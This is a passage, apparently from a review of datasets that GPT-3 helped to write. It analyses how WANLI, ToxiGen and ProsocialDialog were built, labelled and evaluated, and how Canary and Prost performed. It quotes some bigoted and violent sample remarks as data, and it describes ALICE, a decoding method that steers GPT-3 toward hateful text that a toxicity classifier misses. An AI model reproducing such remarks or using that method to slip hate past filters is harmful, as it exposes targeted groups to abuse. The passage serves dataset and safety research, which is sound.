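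Finally, crowdworkers reviewed 118,724 of these pairs, two workers to a pair. Of 300 people who took a qualification test, 69 had passed. Reviewers could discard a pair or revise it. If they kept it, they chose a label without seeing the intended one. The team dropped a pair if either reviewer discarded it, which left 107,885 (91%). Reviewers earned 12 cents a pair, so reviewing cost about $28,500, more than forty times as much as the drafting.

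### Why the team restricted editing

Only 3.54% of the pairs in WANLI contain a human revision, but that figure makes GPT-3's drafts look better than they were. The team kept GPT-3's text when only one of the two reviewers had revised a pair, so reviewers must have wanted to change more than 3.54% of the pairs, though Liu and colleagues don't report how many more.

They had a good reason for the rule, since reviewers who rewrote freely in trials often brought back the habits that had spoiled earlier datasets. Even in the main run, where the instructions asked for minimal changes, many reviewers simplified the pairs in the same way. About three quarters of the revisions that passed the rule changed the length by no more than two words, typically to make clear whom a pronoun referred to or to remove a contradiction within a sentence.

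Liu and colleagues concluded that the best way to use human intelligence at scale is to have people revise and evaluate text instead of writing it freely. People are good at telling whether an example is correct, but they repeat themselves when they have to invent thousands. GPT-3 produces varied examples but often gets them wrong. The argument is persuasive, but the evidence in their WANLI paper supports evaluating much more than revising, because the team tried to keep revision to a minimum.

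The task also suits judges unusually well. When GPT-3 fails to write a contradiction, the result is often a good neutral pair, and the reviewer only has to label it correctly. Relabelling can't fix a false biography or a bigoted counter-narrative, which is probably why raters edited nearly every biography they kept in SynthBio, and why reviewers edited most of the counter-narratives they accepted.

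Judging was sometimes hard too. The two reviewers agreed on labels well above chance (a kappa of 0.60, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). But when two of the researchers relabelled 80 disputed pairs, they agreed on only 49%. Many of the disputes had no clear answer. One depended on whether a fall of "almost half" counts as a fall of half. The team kept the disputed pairs and chose one of the two labels at random for each.

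Later research supports WANLI's decision to hide the intended label from reviewers. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) asked 410 crowdworkers to label quotes from community discussions and showed some of the workers a language model's suggestions. Those workers mostly adopted the suggestions, which shifted the distribution of labels. They were no faster than workers without suggestions, but they felt more confident. If WANLI's reviewers had seen the intended labels, they might well have approved many wrong ones.

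### Gains on outside tests

The team trained the same type of classifier on different datasets and compared the results on eight tests that other researchers had built. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. The third column is for a control classifier trained on the most ambiguous MultiNLI pairs, using as many pairs as WANLI contains.

| Test | All of MultiNLI (393,000) | Ambiguous MultiNLI (103,000) | WANLI (103,000) |
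|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostics: varied features of language | 68.5 | 65.0 | 72.7 |
| HANS: pairs that share many words | 78.1 | 74.9 | 89.3 |
| QNLI: does a sentence answer a question? | 52.7 | 54.4 | 81.4 |
| Winograd NLI: what does a pronoun refer to? | 56.1 | 62.3 | 67.3 |
| NQ-NLI: does a sentence support an answer? | 62.3 | 62.1 | 64.2 |
| Adversarial NLI: pairs written to fool models | 32.4 | 32.7 | 41.1 |
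| FEVER NLI: does Wikipedia support a claim? | 68.3 | 67.4 | 70.1 |
| BIG-Bench NLI: four reasoning sets | 64.7 | 68.8 | 85.2 |

A classifier trained on WANLI did better on all eight tests than one trained on MultiNLI, with about a quarter of the data. Choosing hard examples from MultiNLI was not enough to achieve this, so the new text from GPT-3 must have contributed. The result also held for T5, a second type of model. Training on both datasets gave worse results than training on WANLI alone on seven of the eight tests.

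Some of the gains are less impressive than they look. On Adversarial NLI, 41% is not far above the 33% expected from guessing among three labels. A supplementary comparison gives WANLI lower scores on QNLI and BIG-Bench NLI, 76.8 and 75.4, though both are still well above MultiNLI's. On MultiNLI's test data, the classifier trained on WANLI scored about 80%, compared with 90% for the one trained on MultiNLI. Liu and colleagues also couldn't afford to rebuild the dataset with one stage missing, so their results don't measure how much the reviewers added.

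### What GPT-3 did badly

The prompts were divided equally among the three labels, and so were the intended labels of the filtered drafts. After review, only 15% of the pairs were contradictions. If the pairs that reached reviewers were still evenly divided, more than half of the intended contradictions must have been something else. Liu and colleagues suggest that GPT-3 had learned mostly from coherent text, in which one sentence seldom contradicts the one before. This is the clearest evidence in WANLI for having people judge every draft, because thousands of wrong labels would otherwise have gone into the training data.

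GPT-3 also introduced new patterns into the data. A classifier that saw only the hypothesis guessed the label correctly 41.6% of the time on WANLI and 49.6% on MultiNLI, where chance is a third, so the old cues to the label had weakened. But other words, including "second" and "was", now went with particular labels for no obvious reason. After reading about the Western bias in SynthBio, the team also counted place names and found that the United States accounted for 46% of the mentions in WANLI, up from 26% in MultiNLI.

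Later work suggests that the selection and review did matter. Proebsting and Poliak (2025), in *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, gave three newer models, including GPT-4, the instructions that crowdworkers had received for an older inference dataset, and did not filter the output. Classifiers that saw only the hypothesis were right 86% to 96% of the time, compared with 72% on the human-written original. GPT-4 had used the phrase "swimming in a pool" more than 10,000 times. The prompts and classifiers differed from WANLI's, so the numbers are not directly comparable. Still, labels were easier to guess from the hypothesis alone in the unfiltered drafts than in human-written data, and harder in WANLI.

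Liu and colleagues warned against fully automating the creation of any dataset, mainly because language models can produce toxic or subtly biased text. They had told reviewers to discard anything offensive but admitted that some might have remained. They also argued that a model working alone may be limited to patterns it can already handle, even though new data is meant to teach models more.

The second argument has not held up well for this task. Hosseini, Petrov and colleagues (2024), in *A Synthetic Data Approach for Domain Generalization of NLI Models*, had models write 685,000 pairs and their labels, and people checked only 500. On 11 tests of factual consistency, a small classifier trained on these pairs beat one trained on WANLI by about 7 points on average, and the lead was 2 points for a large classifier. The labels were also balanced, with 31% contradictions. The researchers' majority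 verdict matched the model's label on 80% of the pairs they could settle, so the labels were imperfect but useful. People still contributed indirectly, since the model that wrote the labels had itself learned from MultiNLI. And tests of factual consistency cannot measure the biases that were the main reason for the warning.

### ToxiGen: most drafts go unread

*TOXIGEN* (Hartvigsen, Gabriel and colleagues, 2022) relied on people far less. The dataset was meant to fix toxicity classifiers that treat the name of a minority group as a sign of abuse. GPT-3 wrote all 274,186 statements, which cover 13 minority groups. Half are toxic and half benign, so that a group's name alone would not predict whether a statement is toxic. A word-list check found no slurs or swearwords in 98.2% of the statements, which makes the toxic ones hard for a classifier to spot.

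For each group, the team collected benign sentences from blogs and news articles and toxic ones from hate forums and Reddit. They showed some to GPT-3 and added the best of its replies to the collection until they had 20 to 50 examples of each kind. Each prompt listed five random examples and ended with a hyphen, which led GPT-3 to add another item. For most of the dataset, GPT-3 chose each next word at random from a fixed number of the most likely candidates.

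The team wrote the other 14,174 statements with a method called ALICE, which steers GPT-3 towards sentences that a toxicity classifier gets wrong. It builds several candidate sentences at once, and scores each possible next word by combining two models:

score = 0.5 × log P(word, according to GPT-3) + 0.5 × log P(wrong label, according to the classifier)

When the prompt is toxic, ALICE favours hateful sentences that look harmless to the classifier, and when the prompt is benign, it favours harmless sentences that look hateful. In a sample of drafts that people had judged toxic, the classifier mislabelled 59% of those from ALICE, compared with 27% of those from ordinary sampling.

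People checked 792 statements for a test set, with three crowdworkers reading each, and another 8,960 from the training data, together 3.6% of the dataset. For 90.5% of the test statements, a majority of the three readers thought a person had written them. This result is weaker than it sounds, because the test contained no human-written statements for comparison. Readers who assumed that any ordinary sentence came from a person would have produced the same figure.

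The checks on toxicity matter more, because the team gave every unchecked statement the label of its prompt. In the larger sample, people judged 90% of the ordinary drafts from benign prompts to be harmless, and 93% of those from ALICE. For toxic prompts, they judged only 58% of the ordinary drafts and 67% of ALICE's to be toxic. If those rates hold for the whole dataset, more than 50,000 statements carry a toxic label that reviewers would not have given them. Researchers who re-annotated five toxicity datasets for *Something Just Like TRuST* (2025) found ToxiGen's labels "particularly noisy", and attributed this to copying them from the prompts.

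The human reviewers also made some mistakes. One message thanked "MGTOW" for its support, and they marked it as harmless, probably because they didn't know that MGTOW is a misogynist movement.

Hartvigsen and colleagues fine-tuned two existing classifiers on the noisy data and tested them on three collections of human-written posts. They measured the chance that a classifier scores a random toxic post above a random harmless one, which is 0.5 for guessing. Across these collections, one classifier rose from 0.47–0.60 to 0.66–0.71, and the other from 0.49–0.65 to 0.54–0.70. So a dataset with many wrong labels can still improve a classifier, at least when the classifier starts out close to guessing.

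The team also trained a classifier on the 8,960 human-labelled statements, ran it over the whole dataset and published its predictions as a possible correction to the prompt labels. More than 96% of the statements in ToxiGen had no human label, so for those the classifier's predictions were the only check on the prompt labels.

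## May 2022: how ProsocialDialog was built, turn by turn

In May 2022, two months after ToxiGen, Kim and colleagues released ProsocialDialog. Crowdworkers had read each of its conversations several times, whereas ToxiGen's team had left most of GPT-3's statements unread. The dataset has 58,137 dialogues with 331,362 utterances (single speaker turns), about twenty times as many as DIALOCONAN.

In each dialogue, speaker 1 says something bigoted or describes bad conduct, and speaker 2 tries to guide them towards something better. Kim and colleagues describe GPT-3 as playing the problematic role and people as playing the guiding role, but GPT-3 also drafted speaker 2's first utterance and did not always write speaker 1's.

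| Utterance | Speaker | Who wrote the first version |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Speaker 1 | GPT-3, rewording a seed, or the author of a social media post |
| 2 | Speaker 2 | GPT-3 |
| 3 | Speaker 1 | GPT-3 |
| 4 | Speaker 2 | A crowdworker |
| 5 | Speaker 1 | GPT-3 |
| 6 | Speaker 2 | A crowdworker |

Speaker 2 has 165,681 utterances, half of the dataset. GPT-3 drafted one of these in each dialogue, and crowdworkers wrote the other 107,500 or so as guiding replies. Crowdworkers therefore wrote roughly two thirds of speaker 2's utterances and one third of the whole dataset. If every dialogue received at least one reply from a crowdworker, the totals also imply that about 8,700 dialogues stopped after four utterances.

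### From seed to opening remark

The team filtered three corpora for material suitable for starting a conversation with someone in the wrong. Social Chemistry 101 supplied 62% of the seeds, the Social Bias Inference Corpus 21% and ETHICS 17%.

ProsocialDialog took about 36,000 situations from Social Chemistry 101. The rule of thumb attached to a situation had to be about the person describing it. This included "hoping to spam others" and excluded "Eventually Jack could afford his own plane". The corpus also records the social pressure for or against each action, and the team kept situations with any pressure against the action or strong pressure in favour of it. The second condition probably also helped find bad behaviour, because people are likely to mention a strong expectation most often when someone is failing to meet it.

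ETHICS supplied 9,700 short scenarios that its crowdworkers had labelled as wrong. The Social Bias Inference Corpus supplied 12,000 posts of 10 to 40 words, each with a target group and a written statement of what it implied. Kim and colleagues found such posts more grammatical than the rest, and later used the statements to make rules. The three sets of seeds add up to almost exactly the number of finished dialogues, so the team seems to have made one dialogue from each seed.

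Most seeds were fragments, so the team used few-shot prompting, showing GPT-3 some examples of fragments turned into first-person sentences and having it convert the rest. GPT-3 turned "not getting treatment for my sick child" into "I'm not going to get treatment for my sick child". The rewording can add meaning. The fragment leaves open whether the parent has refused treatment or just hasn't arranged it, but the new sentence describes a decision.

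The team left the biased posts as they were, since people had already written them as remarks to others. So in about a fifth of the dialogues, someone on Reddit, Twitter or a hate site wrote the opening line, and GPT-3 wrote that speaker's later lines.

### A problematic speaker and an inquisitive one

GPT-3 drafted the next two utterances from a prompt that had it write both speakers, one problematic and one inquisitive.

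The inquisitive speaker asked about the opening remark. Kim and colleagues wanted the question to restate the remark, as in "Why do you want to tell everyone about this?", because a bare "Why?" shows less attention. They included questions that did this in the prompt as examples. They cite psychological research suggesting that people are more open to criticism from someone who has first shown an interest in them.

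The problematic speaker answered next. A language model continues a text in the manner in which it began, so after a callous remark and a question about it, the model is likely to produce more callousness. Earlier research had documented how easily large models follow toxic input, and the same tendency helps explain why the chatbots of 2020 went along with offensive users. Kim and colleagues decided to use this tendency, which makes a model unreliable for giving advice but lets it write a wrongdoer's lines convincingly.

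One reason for giving the part to GPT-3 instead of people was that it could produce many more remarks than paid writers. On the risk of harm to the writers, the team cites research on content moderators and Philip Zimbardo's 1973 article on the ethics of the Stanford prison experiment, in which students playing guards mistreated students playing prisoners. Typing a few nasty sentences is very different from guarding a mock prison for days, so the comparison adds little to the case, and the argument from scale would have been enough on its own.

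### Rules first, then the reply

After three utterances had been drafted, a crowdworker took over. Workers had to pass a qualification test, and the team checked their work and gave them feedback throughout.

A worker's first job was to pick one or two rules of thumb that applied to the conversation. The page offered candidates, and their origin depended on the seed:

- For Social Chemistry 101 seeds, they were the rules that crowdworkers had already written for that situation.
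- For ETHICS seeds, they were five rules from a model that Forbes and colleagues had trained on Social Chemistry 101.
- For biased posts, the team put a phrase such as "It's wrong to think" in front of the stereotype that the post implied. "Asians are not suitable for Hollywood movies" became a rule against thinking so.

If none of the candidate rules fitted, the worker wrote a new one. New rules outnumbered selected ones by 6 to 4, probably because the candidates concerned only the opening remark. One published dialogue starts with a parent who has told a child that there are monsters under the bed, and the rule is "You shouldn't scare your kids." By the fifth utterance the parent is asking "Why do I have to be honest with my children?", and the rules are about honesty and being a good role model, which no one could have prepared from the opening remark.

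The finished dataset contains 160,295 rules, described as unique in its published abstract. Dialogues have 3.3 rules on average, which makes about 190,000 uses in all, so more than three quarters of the rules must occur exactly once. Many differ only in wording. For example, "It's important to help others in need" and "You should look out for others" count as separate rules, and both occur in the same conversation.

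The worker then wrote the guiding reply, following five instructions: base it on the chosen rules, suggest better behaviour kindly, explain what good would come of it, try to make the speaker want to change, and show empathy wherever possible. In the instructions' example, the speaker won't talk to their family, and the reply suggests "a nice dinner with your parent". Workers who saw nothing wrong in the conversation could answer as they liked, without a rule.

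Another reason Kim and colleagues tied every reply to a rule was that norms differ between countries and change over time. They hoped a chatbot that had learned to argue from a stated rule would adapt when given a different one.

GPT-3 then wrote speaker 1's response to the advice, and a second round began with new rules and another reply. If speaker 1 had accepted the advice by then, the worker was instructed to be positive, thankful and encouraging.

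### Compulsory revision and two rounds of checks

Each worker also proofread the earlier turns and had to revise at least one utterance per dialogue. They could change the previous worker's reply as well as GPT-3's lines. Kim and colleagues found that GPT-3's lines were fluent but didn't stay coherent with the conversation, and that some workers' replies were harsh or accusatory.

ProsocialDialog required workers to edit at least one utterance, whereas WANLI discouraged editing because free rewriting brought back bad habits. The requirement makes it harder to approve a dialogue without reading it, but it also makes the edit count a poor measure of quality. Workers changed an average of 1.1 of three utterances in the first round and 1.7 of five in the second. The first average is barely above the minimum of one. Some of those workers may have changed a good line only because an edit was required,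 and others may have stopped at one when two lines were bad.

After both rounds, three workers read each complete dialogue and reported it if it was incoherent or its guidance was inappropriate. The team modified the 13.9% of dialogues that at least one worker reported. One more worker then read each dialogue, and the team modified the 3.5% reported in this second check.

Kim and colleagues call this a sharp fall, but the first check had three readers per dialogue and the second had one. In the first check, two or more readers reported 1.6% of the dialogues. Combined with the share reported by at least one reader, this means that a single reader reported between 5.2% and 5.7% of dialogues on average. The 3.5% reported in the second check is therefore an improvement of about a third. Because readers in the first check seldom objected to the same dialogues, another three readers would probably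 have found many more to report.

The checks missed some problems. In one of the published samples, speaker 1 plans to knee people in the face when they kneel for the national anthem, and the fifth utterance reads "That's why I'm going to kneel you." In another, a worker rebukes a speaker for hating Asians and asks who would then make "all that delicious Chinese food you love so much". The worker is using a stereotype to oppose the hatred. Such replies are hard to catch by asking whether the guidance is inappropriate, because the guidance is sound and only the argument for it is bad.

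### Three votes on every remark

The last step was to label how serious each of speaker 1's remarks was, so that a chatbot could learn when to give advice at all. Three workers read the conversation up to that point and chose one of three classes:

- *Needs Intervention* covers emergencies, in which someone should contact another person instead of relying on a chatbot. The examples include self-harm, medical problems, threats of violence and illegal activities, especially those that harm others.
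- *Needs Caution* covers remarks that are rude, unethical, biased, dangerous or likely to cause needless conflict, but are not emergencies.
- *Casual* covers everything else, including polite disagreement and speakers who admit they were wrong.

The team gave workers a long list of examples for each class, whereas earlier projects had often used a short test, such as whether a message would be acceptable in a friendly chat with a stranger. They also avoided marking whole topics as unsafe, so a mention of someone's religion or ethnicity should not count against a remark the way it did with Zo.

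Most projects would have taken the majority vote. Here the combination of votes decided the final label.

| Votes from the three workers | Final label | Share of remarks |
|---|---|---|
| Three for Casual | Casual | 17% |
| One for Needs Caution, two for Casual | Possibly Needs Caution | 13% |
| Two for Needs Caution, one for Casual | Probably Needs Caution | 15% |
| Three for Needs Caution | Needs Caution | 42% |
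| At least one for Needs Intervention | Needs Intervention | 13% |

One vote is enough to label a remark Needs Intervention because missing an emergency could be disastrous. Under majority voting, only 6% of remarks would have had this label, so more than half of the Needs Intervention labels rest on one worker's judgment. The share of remarks with this label also depends on the number of voters. With ten per remark and the same rule, it could only have been higher.

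Every worker also wrote a sentence explaining their vote, and Kim and colleagues published the votes and explanations along with the labels, so readers can see why workers disagreed. In one example, speaker 1 says they want to make someone's life miserable and wonders about threatening him. Two workers voted for Needs Intervention, and both mentioned the threat. The third voted for Needs Caution and wrote that the speaker did not care about hurting the other person. All three described the remark accurately but differed over which part of it mattered.

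To measure how far the workers agreed overall, the team used Krippendorff's alpha. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, defines it as

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

where Dₒ is the disagreement that actually occurred and Dₑ is the disagreement one would expect by chance. Alpha is 1 if everyone always agrees and 0 if the votes have nothing to do with the remarks. For ProsocialDialog it was 0.49, so the workers disagreed about half as often as chance would predict.

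A rough calculation turns this into something more concrete. Suppose workers chose the classes about as often as the majority labels suggest: 31% Casual, 63% Needs Caution and 6% Needs Intervention. Two votes drawn at random would then differ with probability

Dₑ = 1 − (0.31² + 0.63² + 0.06²) ≈ 0.50

and an alpha of 0.49 gives Dₒ = 0.51 × 0.50, or about 0.26. Two workers reading the same remark would give different votes about a quarter of the time. Three quarters sounds like solid agreement, but two votes drawn at random would match about half the time anyway because one class is so common, and alpha corrects for that.

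Kim and colleagues say that 0.49 implies good agreement, which is generous. Social scientists commonly want at least 0.8, draw only tentative conclusions from data between 0.667 and 0.8, and discard anything lower. But that convention is meant for research in which each item has one correct code and disagreement is error, and there may be no correct answer to whether a prank is merely rude or dangerous. *All that Agrees Is Not Gold* compared the judgments of more than 100 crowd raters with those of safety experts on 350 human-chatbot conversations. The disagreements followed patterns in the structure and content of the conversations, and the paper recommends using them as information instead of removing them.

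The intermediate labels in ProsocialDialog show how the three workers' votes split between Casual and Needs Caution. A single vote for Needs Intervention, however, overrides the other two, so a remark that all three workers thought was an emergency gets the same label as one that two of them thought harmless. Telling these cases apart requires the raw votes.

The labels can change during a conversation. Some conversations move from remarks that need caution to casual ones when the speaker accepts the advice, and others start casually and end in emergencies. No conversation went from Needs Intervention to Casual, because the team told workers that a chatbot's replies cannot resolve such a situation. This pattern is therefore not evidence about whether talking helps in an emergency.

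### The fire-alarm dialogue, line by line

A short dialogue about a prank in Kim and colleagues' paper shows most of these steps, including where the result differs from the plan.

Speaker 1 begins by saying they want to "cause a panic by pulling the fire alarm as a prank". This isn't a slur against a group, so the seed must come from Social Chemistry 101 or ETHICS, and GPT-3 turned it into a first-person sentence. The label is Needs Caution, which means all three workers voted for it. The rule of thumb is "It's wrong to pull a fire alarm when there's no fire." A Social Chemistry 101 worker, the model that proposed rules for ETHICS seeds, or a ProsocialDialog worker could have written it.

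At this point in the pipeline, speaker 2 should ask a question drafted by GPT-3, but the published reply contains no question. It calls the prank "a mean way to waste your time" and advises the other speaker to stop thinking about it. Either GPT-3 didn't follow its examples or a reviewer rewrote the line. The published data includes the final text of each utterance but not the original draft, so a reader can't tell which.

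In the third utterance, GPT-3 is supposed to continue the misconduct, but its speaker gives in at once, saying, "You are right, what the hell am I thinking." The workers unanimously labeled this Casual, and the dialogue contains no further rules.

A crowdworker wrote the fourth utterance. The instructions say to encourage a speaker who has come to agree, but the worker instead explained that a false alarm is a crime, that it wastes the fire department's resources, and that the speaker would be in serious trouble if caught. This would have been a good answer to the opening remark. The reply also shows how loosely people applied the safety classes. Needs Intervention includes illegal activities, and this worker considered the prank a crime, yet none of the three people who voted on the opening remark chose that class.

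GPT-3's speaker then decides that the prank sounds like "way too much work" and that someone might get mad. The speaker had already dropped the idea two utterances earlier, an inconsistency of the sort that the proofreading was meant to remove. The label is again Casual.

In the last utterance, a worker says they are glad the speaker has changed their mind, and adds that people who hear too many false alarms might ignore a real one and get hurt. This is the best argument in the conversation, but it comes after the speaker has already agreed.

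Other dialogues have more stubborn speakers. The speaker who wants to knee kneeling protesters keeps the Needs Intervention label throughout, and the parent with the monsters is still arguing in the fifth utterance. The workers in that dialogue are much less gentle than the instructions asked. One tells the parent, "You are lying to your child and scaring her on purpose."

### What the work asked of the crowdworkers

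The 212 people who did this work cast 497,043 votes, each with a written reason. That is an average of about 2,300 votes per person, on top of some 500 guiding replies and 1,100 complete dialogues to check. The work was probably divided unevenly, so some people must have read far more. Because they used GPT-3, they did not have to invent hateful remarks, but people still had to read a six-utterance dialogue about nine times before it was finished.

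Kim and colleagues paid about 15 dollars an hour, warned workers about the content, put a feedback box on every page and answered messages within 24 hours. They also recommended Crisis Text Line, which offers free support by text message at any hour. Mechanical Turk doesn't pay for returned tasks, so workers who returned an upsetting item earned nothing for it. Daily limits and weekly meetings, like those Fanton and colleagues arranged for their interns, are much harder to apply to people who work for many employers at once through a website.

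Although the team trained their own chatbot only on speaker 2's replies, they published speaker 1's half of the conversations too. They recognised that someone else could use that half to train a chatbot that produces disturbing or dangerous remarks, but they reasoned that a chatbot can't learn to answer such remarks without seeing them.

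## What models trained on ProsocialDialog learned in 2022

Kim and colleagues trained two models on ProsocialDialog. Canary takes a conversation and generates a safety label, followed by the rules of thumb that apply. Prost generates the guiding speaker's next reply, and one version writes a rule of thumb before the reply.

Both models are long superseded. In the dataset's code repository, Kim and colleagues direct users from Prost to COSMO, a later chatbot introduced in *SODA* (Kim, Hessel and colleagues, 2022) and trained mainly on conversations written by GPT-3.5. COSMO was itself later a small baseline next to GPT-4o in *Breakdowns in Conversational AI* (2026). The 2022 experiments are still evidence of what the data could teach a model of that time.

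One model could have done both jobs, but a separate Canary can work with any chatbot, including one that its user can't retrain. Its labels can also trigger a handover from the chatbot to a person. SODA used Canary to filter its generated conversations and discarded the 4.3% labelled Needs Intervention.

### Canary: a label with a reason

Most earlier safety classifiers returned a verdict and nothing else. Canary is a version of T5 that generates text, so it can also write down what is wrong. For one remark, the text it has to learn is the label Needs Caution followed by "It is wrong to call 911 just for fun." Training maximises

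p(s, r | c)

where c is the conversation so far, s is the safety label and r is the set of rules. For a Casual remark, r is empty. The team also added everyday conversations from three older datasets as Casual examples, so that Canary would see a wider range of harmless talk.

The test dialogues contain roughly 25,000 labelled remarks. Plain T5, fine-tuned on ProsocialDialog, chose the correct label out of five 73.4% of the time. A classifier first trained on the provocation data of Xu, Ju and colleagues reached 72.1%. The best version of Canary reached 77.1%. It started from Delphi, a model already trained on 1.7 million ethical judgments of everyday situations.

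Training first on rules of thumb made little difference to the accuracy of the labels. A model that had first trained on Social Chemistry 101 scored 73.1%, slightly below plain T5. One that had first trained on the Moral Integrity Corpus, in which crowdworkers wrote rules of thumb about chatbots' answers, scored 74.0%. By comparison, starting from Delphi, which had trained on far more judgments, removed about one error in seven.

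A model that always answered Needs Caution, the most common label, would score about 42%. A perfect score is probably impossible, because Possibly Needs Caution and Probably Needs Caution differ by a single worker's vote, and some of Canary's errors must come from which three people read the remark. Overall accuracy also gives little information about the errors that matter most. Only 13% of remarks are labeled Needs Intervention, so a model could miss all of them and still score 87%.

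Kim and colleagues also compared Canary's rules with the ones that workers had attached to the same remarks. Word overlap, on a scale of 0 to 100, was 43.3 for Canary and 38.9 for T5. This measure underrates both models, because many of the dataset's rules differ only in wording, and a model would score low for writing a differently worded version of the rule the worker chose.

### Prost: does writing a rule first help?

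Prost (for "Prosocial Transformer") started from the same 2.7-billion-parameter, Reddit-trained model as BlenderBot. The team fine-tuned it on speaker 2's replies and on six datasets of everyday conversation. They warned that a chatbot trained on ProsocialDialog alone could become too negative.

One version learned to write only the reply u, which means maximising p(u | c). The other learned to write a rule and then the reply:

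p(r, u | c) = p(r | c) × p(u | c, r)

This version has to settle on a norm before it answers, and the reply can then build on that norm.

The rule made little difference on automatic measures. On ProsocialDialog, the reply-only version had a perplexity of 6.31 and the rule-first version 6.22. Perplexity was 6.16 when the same base model received the worker's own rule along with the conversation, so even the correct rule made the worker's reply only slightly easier to predict.

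Human judges saw a modest benefit from the rule-first version, preferring it overall in 29.6% of comparisons and the reply-only version in 21.9%. They called the rest ties. If these percentages describe 400 verdicts, the rule-first version won 118 to 88, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 4% of the time. The rule-first version did slightly worse on respectfulness (9.7% to 10.9%), which is plausible for a chatbot that starts from a rule its partner has broken.

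Gupta, Liu and colleagues (2022) found in *DialGuide* that training a chatbot with rules of thumb made no clear difference to safety. Crowdworkers judged its replies to 100 conversations from ProsocialDialog. They rated 83.0% of the replies safe before the chatbot was trained on this data, 91.3% after it was trained on safe replies with rules of thumb, and 92.3% after it was trained on safe replies without them. The example replies seem to have been enough to improve safety.

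Gupta and colleagues still thought rules were useful, because a developer can edit a rule without retraining the model. But they found rules of thumb too generic. "It is bad to be racist" applies to any racist remark and suggests no particular answer. Rules of thumb also don't state when they apply, so a program has trouble picking the relevant one. The researchers instead wrote guidelines of the form "if x, then y". In an automatic check, 96% of replies followed the guideline after training on such guidelines, compared with 62% after training on rules of thumb. Crowdworkers' ratings were much closer, at 89% and 86%.

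### Prost against GPT-3

For the main human evaluation, Kim and colleagues sampled 400 test examples from ProsocialDialog. Judges on Mechanical Turk compared two replies from different models on how prosocial, engaged, respectful and coherent they were, and on which was better overall. The table shows the results for the rule-first version of Prost, as percentages of comparisons. Instruct GPT-3 is a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained further to follow instructions.

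| Opponent | Prost better overall | Tie | Opponent better overall | Prost more prosocial | Opponent more prosocial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 75.2 | 14.1 | 10.7 | 63.4 | 9.3 |
| Instruct GPT-3 | 59.1 | 20.7 | 20.2 | 51.9 | 11.9 |
| DialoGPT, fine-tuned on Prost's data | 40.2 | 39.9 | 19.8 | 28.3 | 10.5 |
| Prost, reply only | 29.6 | 48.3 | 21.9 | 17.1 | 12.9 |

Prost outperformed GPT-3 despite being far smaller, and most of its advantage seems to have come from its training data rather than anything special about the model. After training on the same data as Prost, DialoGPT, an older Reddit chatbot, came much closer to Prost than either version of GPT-3 did.

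The test also favoured Prost. The test dialogues came from the same process as its training dialogues, while GPT-3, as Kim and colleagues point out, had not been trained on the dataset. The judges worked on the same platform as the people who wrote the replies, and may have shared their idea of a good one. On prosociality, they had to say which reply "better implies that the other speaker should behave prosocially, ethically, and follow social norms". A chatbot that quotes norms at people will do well by that measure, but one that asks a tactful question may not. The judges were also onlookers, so their preferences are weak evidence of how someone receiving the advice would take it.

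A later experiment gives some idea of how much the familiar test material helped. In *Using In-Context Learning to Improve Dialogue Safety*, Meade, Gella and colleagues (2023) gave Meta's 30-billion-parameter OPT model ten example conversations from ProsocialDialog in its prompt, chosen to resemble the conversation it had to answer. Judges compared its replies with those of the same model without examples. On new ProsocialDialog conversations, they found the replies written with examples more prosocial in 71% of cases and those written without them in 9%. On unfamiliar material from DiaSafety, a collection of remarks that tend to provoke unsafe answers, the advantage was smaller but still large, at 57% to 14%.

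Meade and colleagues fine-tuned a smaller OPT model on everyday conversation and the safe replies in ProsocialDialog and another dataset. On DiaSafety, a classifier rated 74.2% of its replies safe, up from 57.8%. Putting ten ProsocialDialog examples in the prompt reached 77.6% without any training. The fine-tuned model's replies were also duller and less relevant. GPT-3.5 chose them in 42% of comparisons with the other models, against 69% for the replies written with examples.

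In one exchange, a speaker asked, "Do you really think that blacks are genetically inferior?", which sounds like a challenge to someone else's racism. The fine-tuned model called the question a bit racist and proposed "an intervention for this friend". It had learned to object without working out who deserved the objection. The model was also trained on other data, so it is impossible to tell how much of this behavior came from ProsocialDialog.

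### Replies to real Reddit comments

Kim and colleagues also ran their own test on the 2,000 Reddit conversations that Baheti and colleagues had collected for *Just Say No*. They scored the replies automatically. One program looked for words and phrases on a list, and two classifiers detected whether a reply was offensive and whether it agreed or disagreed with the comment before it. The table gives percentages of replies.

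| Model | Agrees | Disagrees | Offensive | Listed bad words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DialoGPT | 13.8 | 6.6 | 29.6 | 5.6 |
| BlenderBot | 24.2 | 14.0 | 19.6 | 7.8 |
| BlenderBot 2 | 2.7 | 2.0 | 12.7 | 5.3 |
| GPT-3 | 18.6 | 11.2 | 41.0 | 26.6 |
| Instruct GPT-3 | 6.7 | 3.3 | 2.7 | 6.7 |
| Prost, reply only | 7.3 | 14.8 | 6.0 | 4.7 |
| Prost, rule first | 4.6 | 38.7 | 19.3 | 13.3 |

The newer chatbots had mostly stopped either agreeing with comments or objecting to them. About 90% of Instruct GPT-3's replies took no side. Rule-first Prost disagreed 38.7% of the time, far more than any other model. A model should disagree well below 100% of the time on this test, because Baheti and colleagues picked half of the conversations at random and many of the comments deserved no objection.

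Reply-only Prost disagreed only slightly more often than BlenderBot, which started from the same Reddit model (14.8% against 14.0%), but it agreed much less often (7.3% against 24.2%). So learning from the workers' replies mainly taught the model not to agree with a remark, and only the version that wrote a rule objected often. Writing a rule had a much bigger effect here than when judges compared the two versions directly. Some of that effect may come from the classifier, which was weak at spotting disagreement and may have recognised it more easily in phrases like "It's wrong to".

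The rule-first version also produced more text that the programs flagged as offensive, 19.3% against 6.0%, and more words from a list of bad words. Kim and colleagues think the rules caused this. A rule such as "It's not right to think gay people are animals" repeats the insult to reject it, so a classifier that relies on certain words and handles "not" badly will flag the rule as abuse.

That explanation fits what other researchers had found about classifiers that treat the name of a group as a sign of abuse. Meade and colleagues suspected a similar fault when their own model did worse on a toxicity scorer that reads each reply without its context. Both explanations are conjectures, which people could have tested by reading the flagged replies. Some of the flags may also be fair, since a gay reader might not welcome a chatbot that spells out the comparison with animals, even to condemn it.

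### Putting the rule in GPT-3's prompt

The rules could also be used without training the chatbot. Kim and colleagues took 600 examples from ProsocialDialog that Canary had labelled as needing caution or intervention, and had GPT-3 answer each one under two prompts. One prompt only introduced a conversation between two speakers and left GPT-3 to write the next line. The other added that speaker 2 "is trying to gently explain" a rule that Canary supplied.

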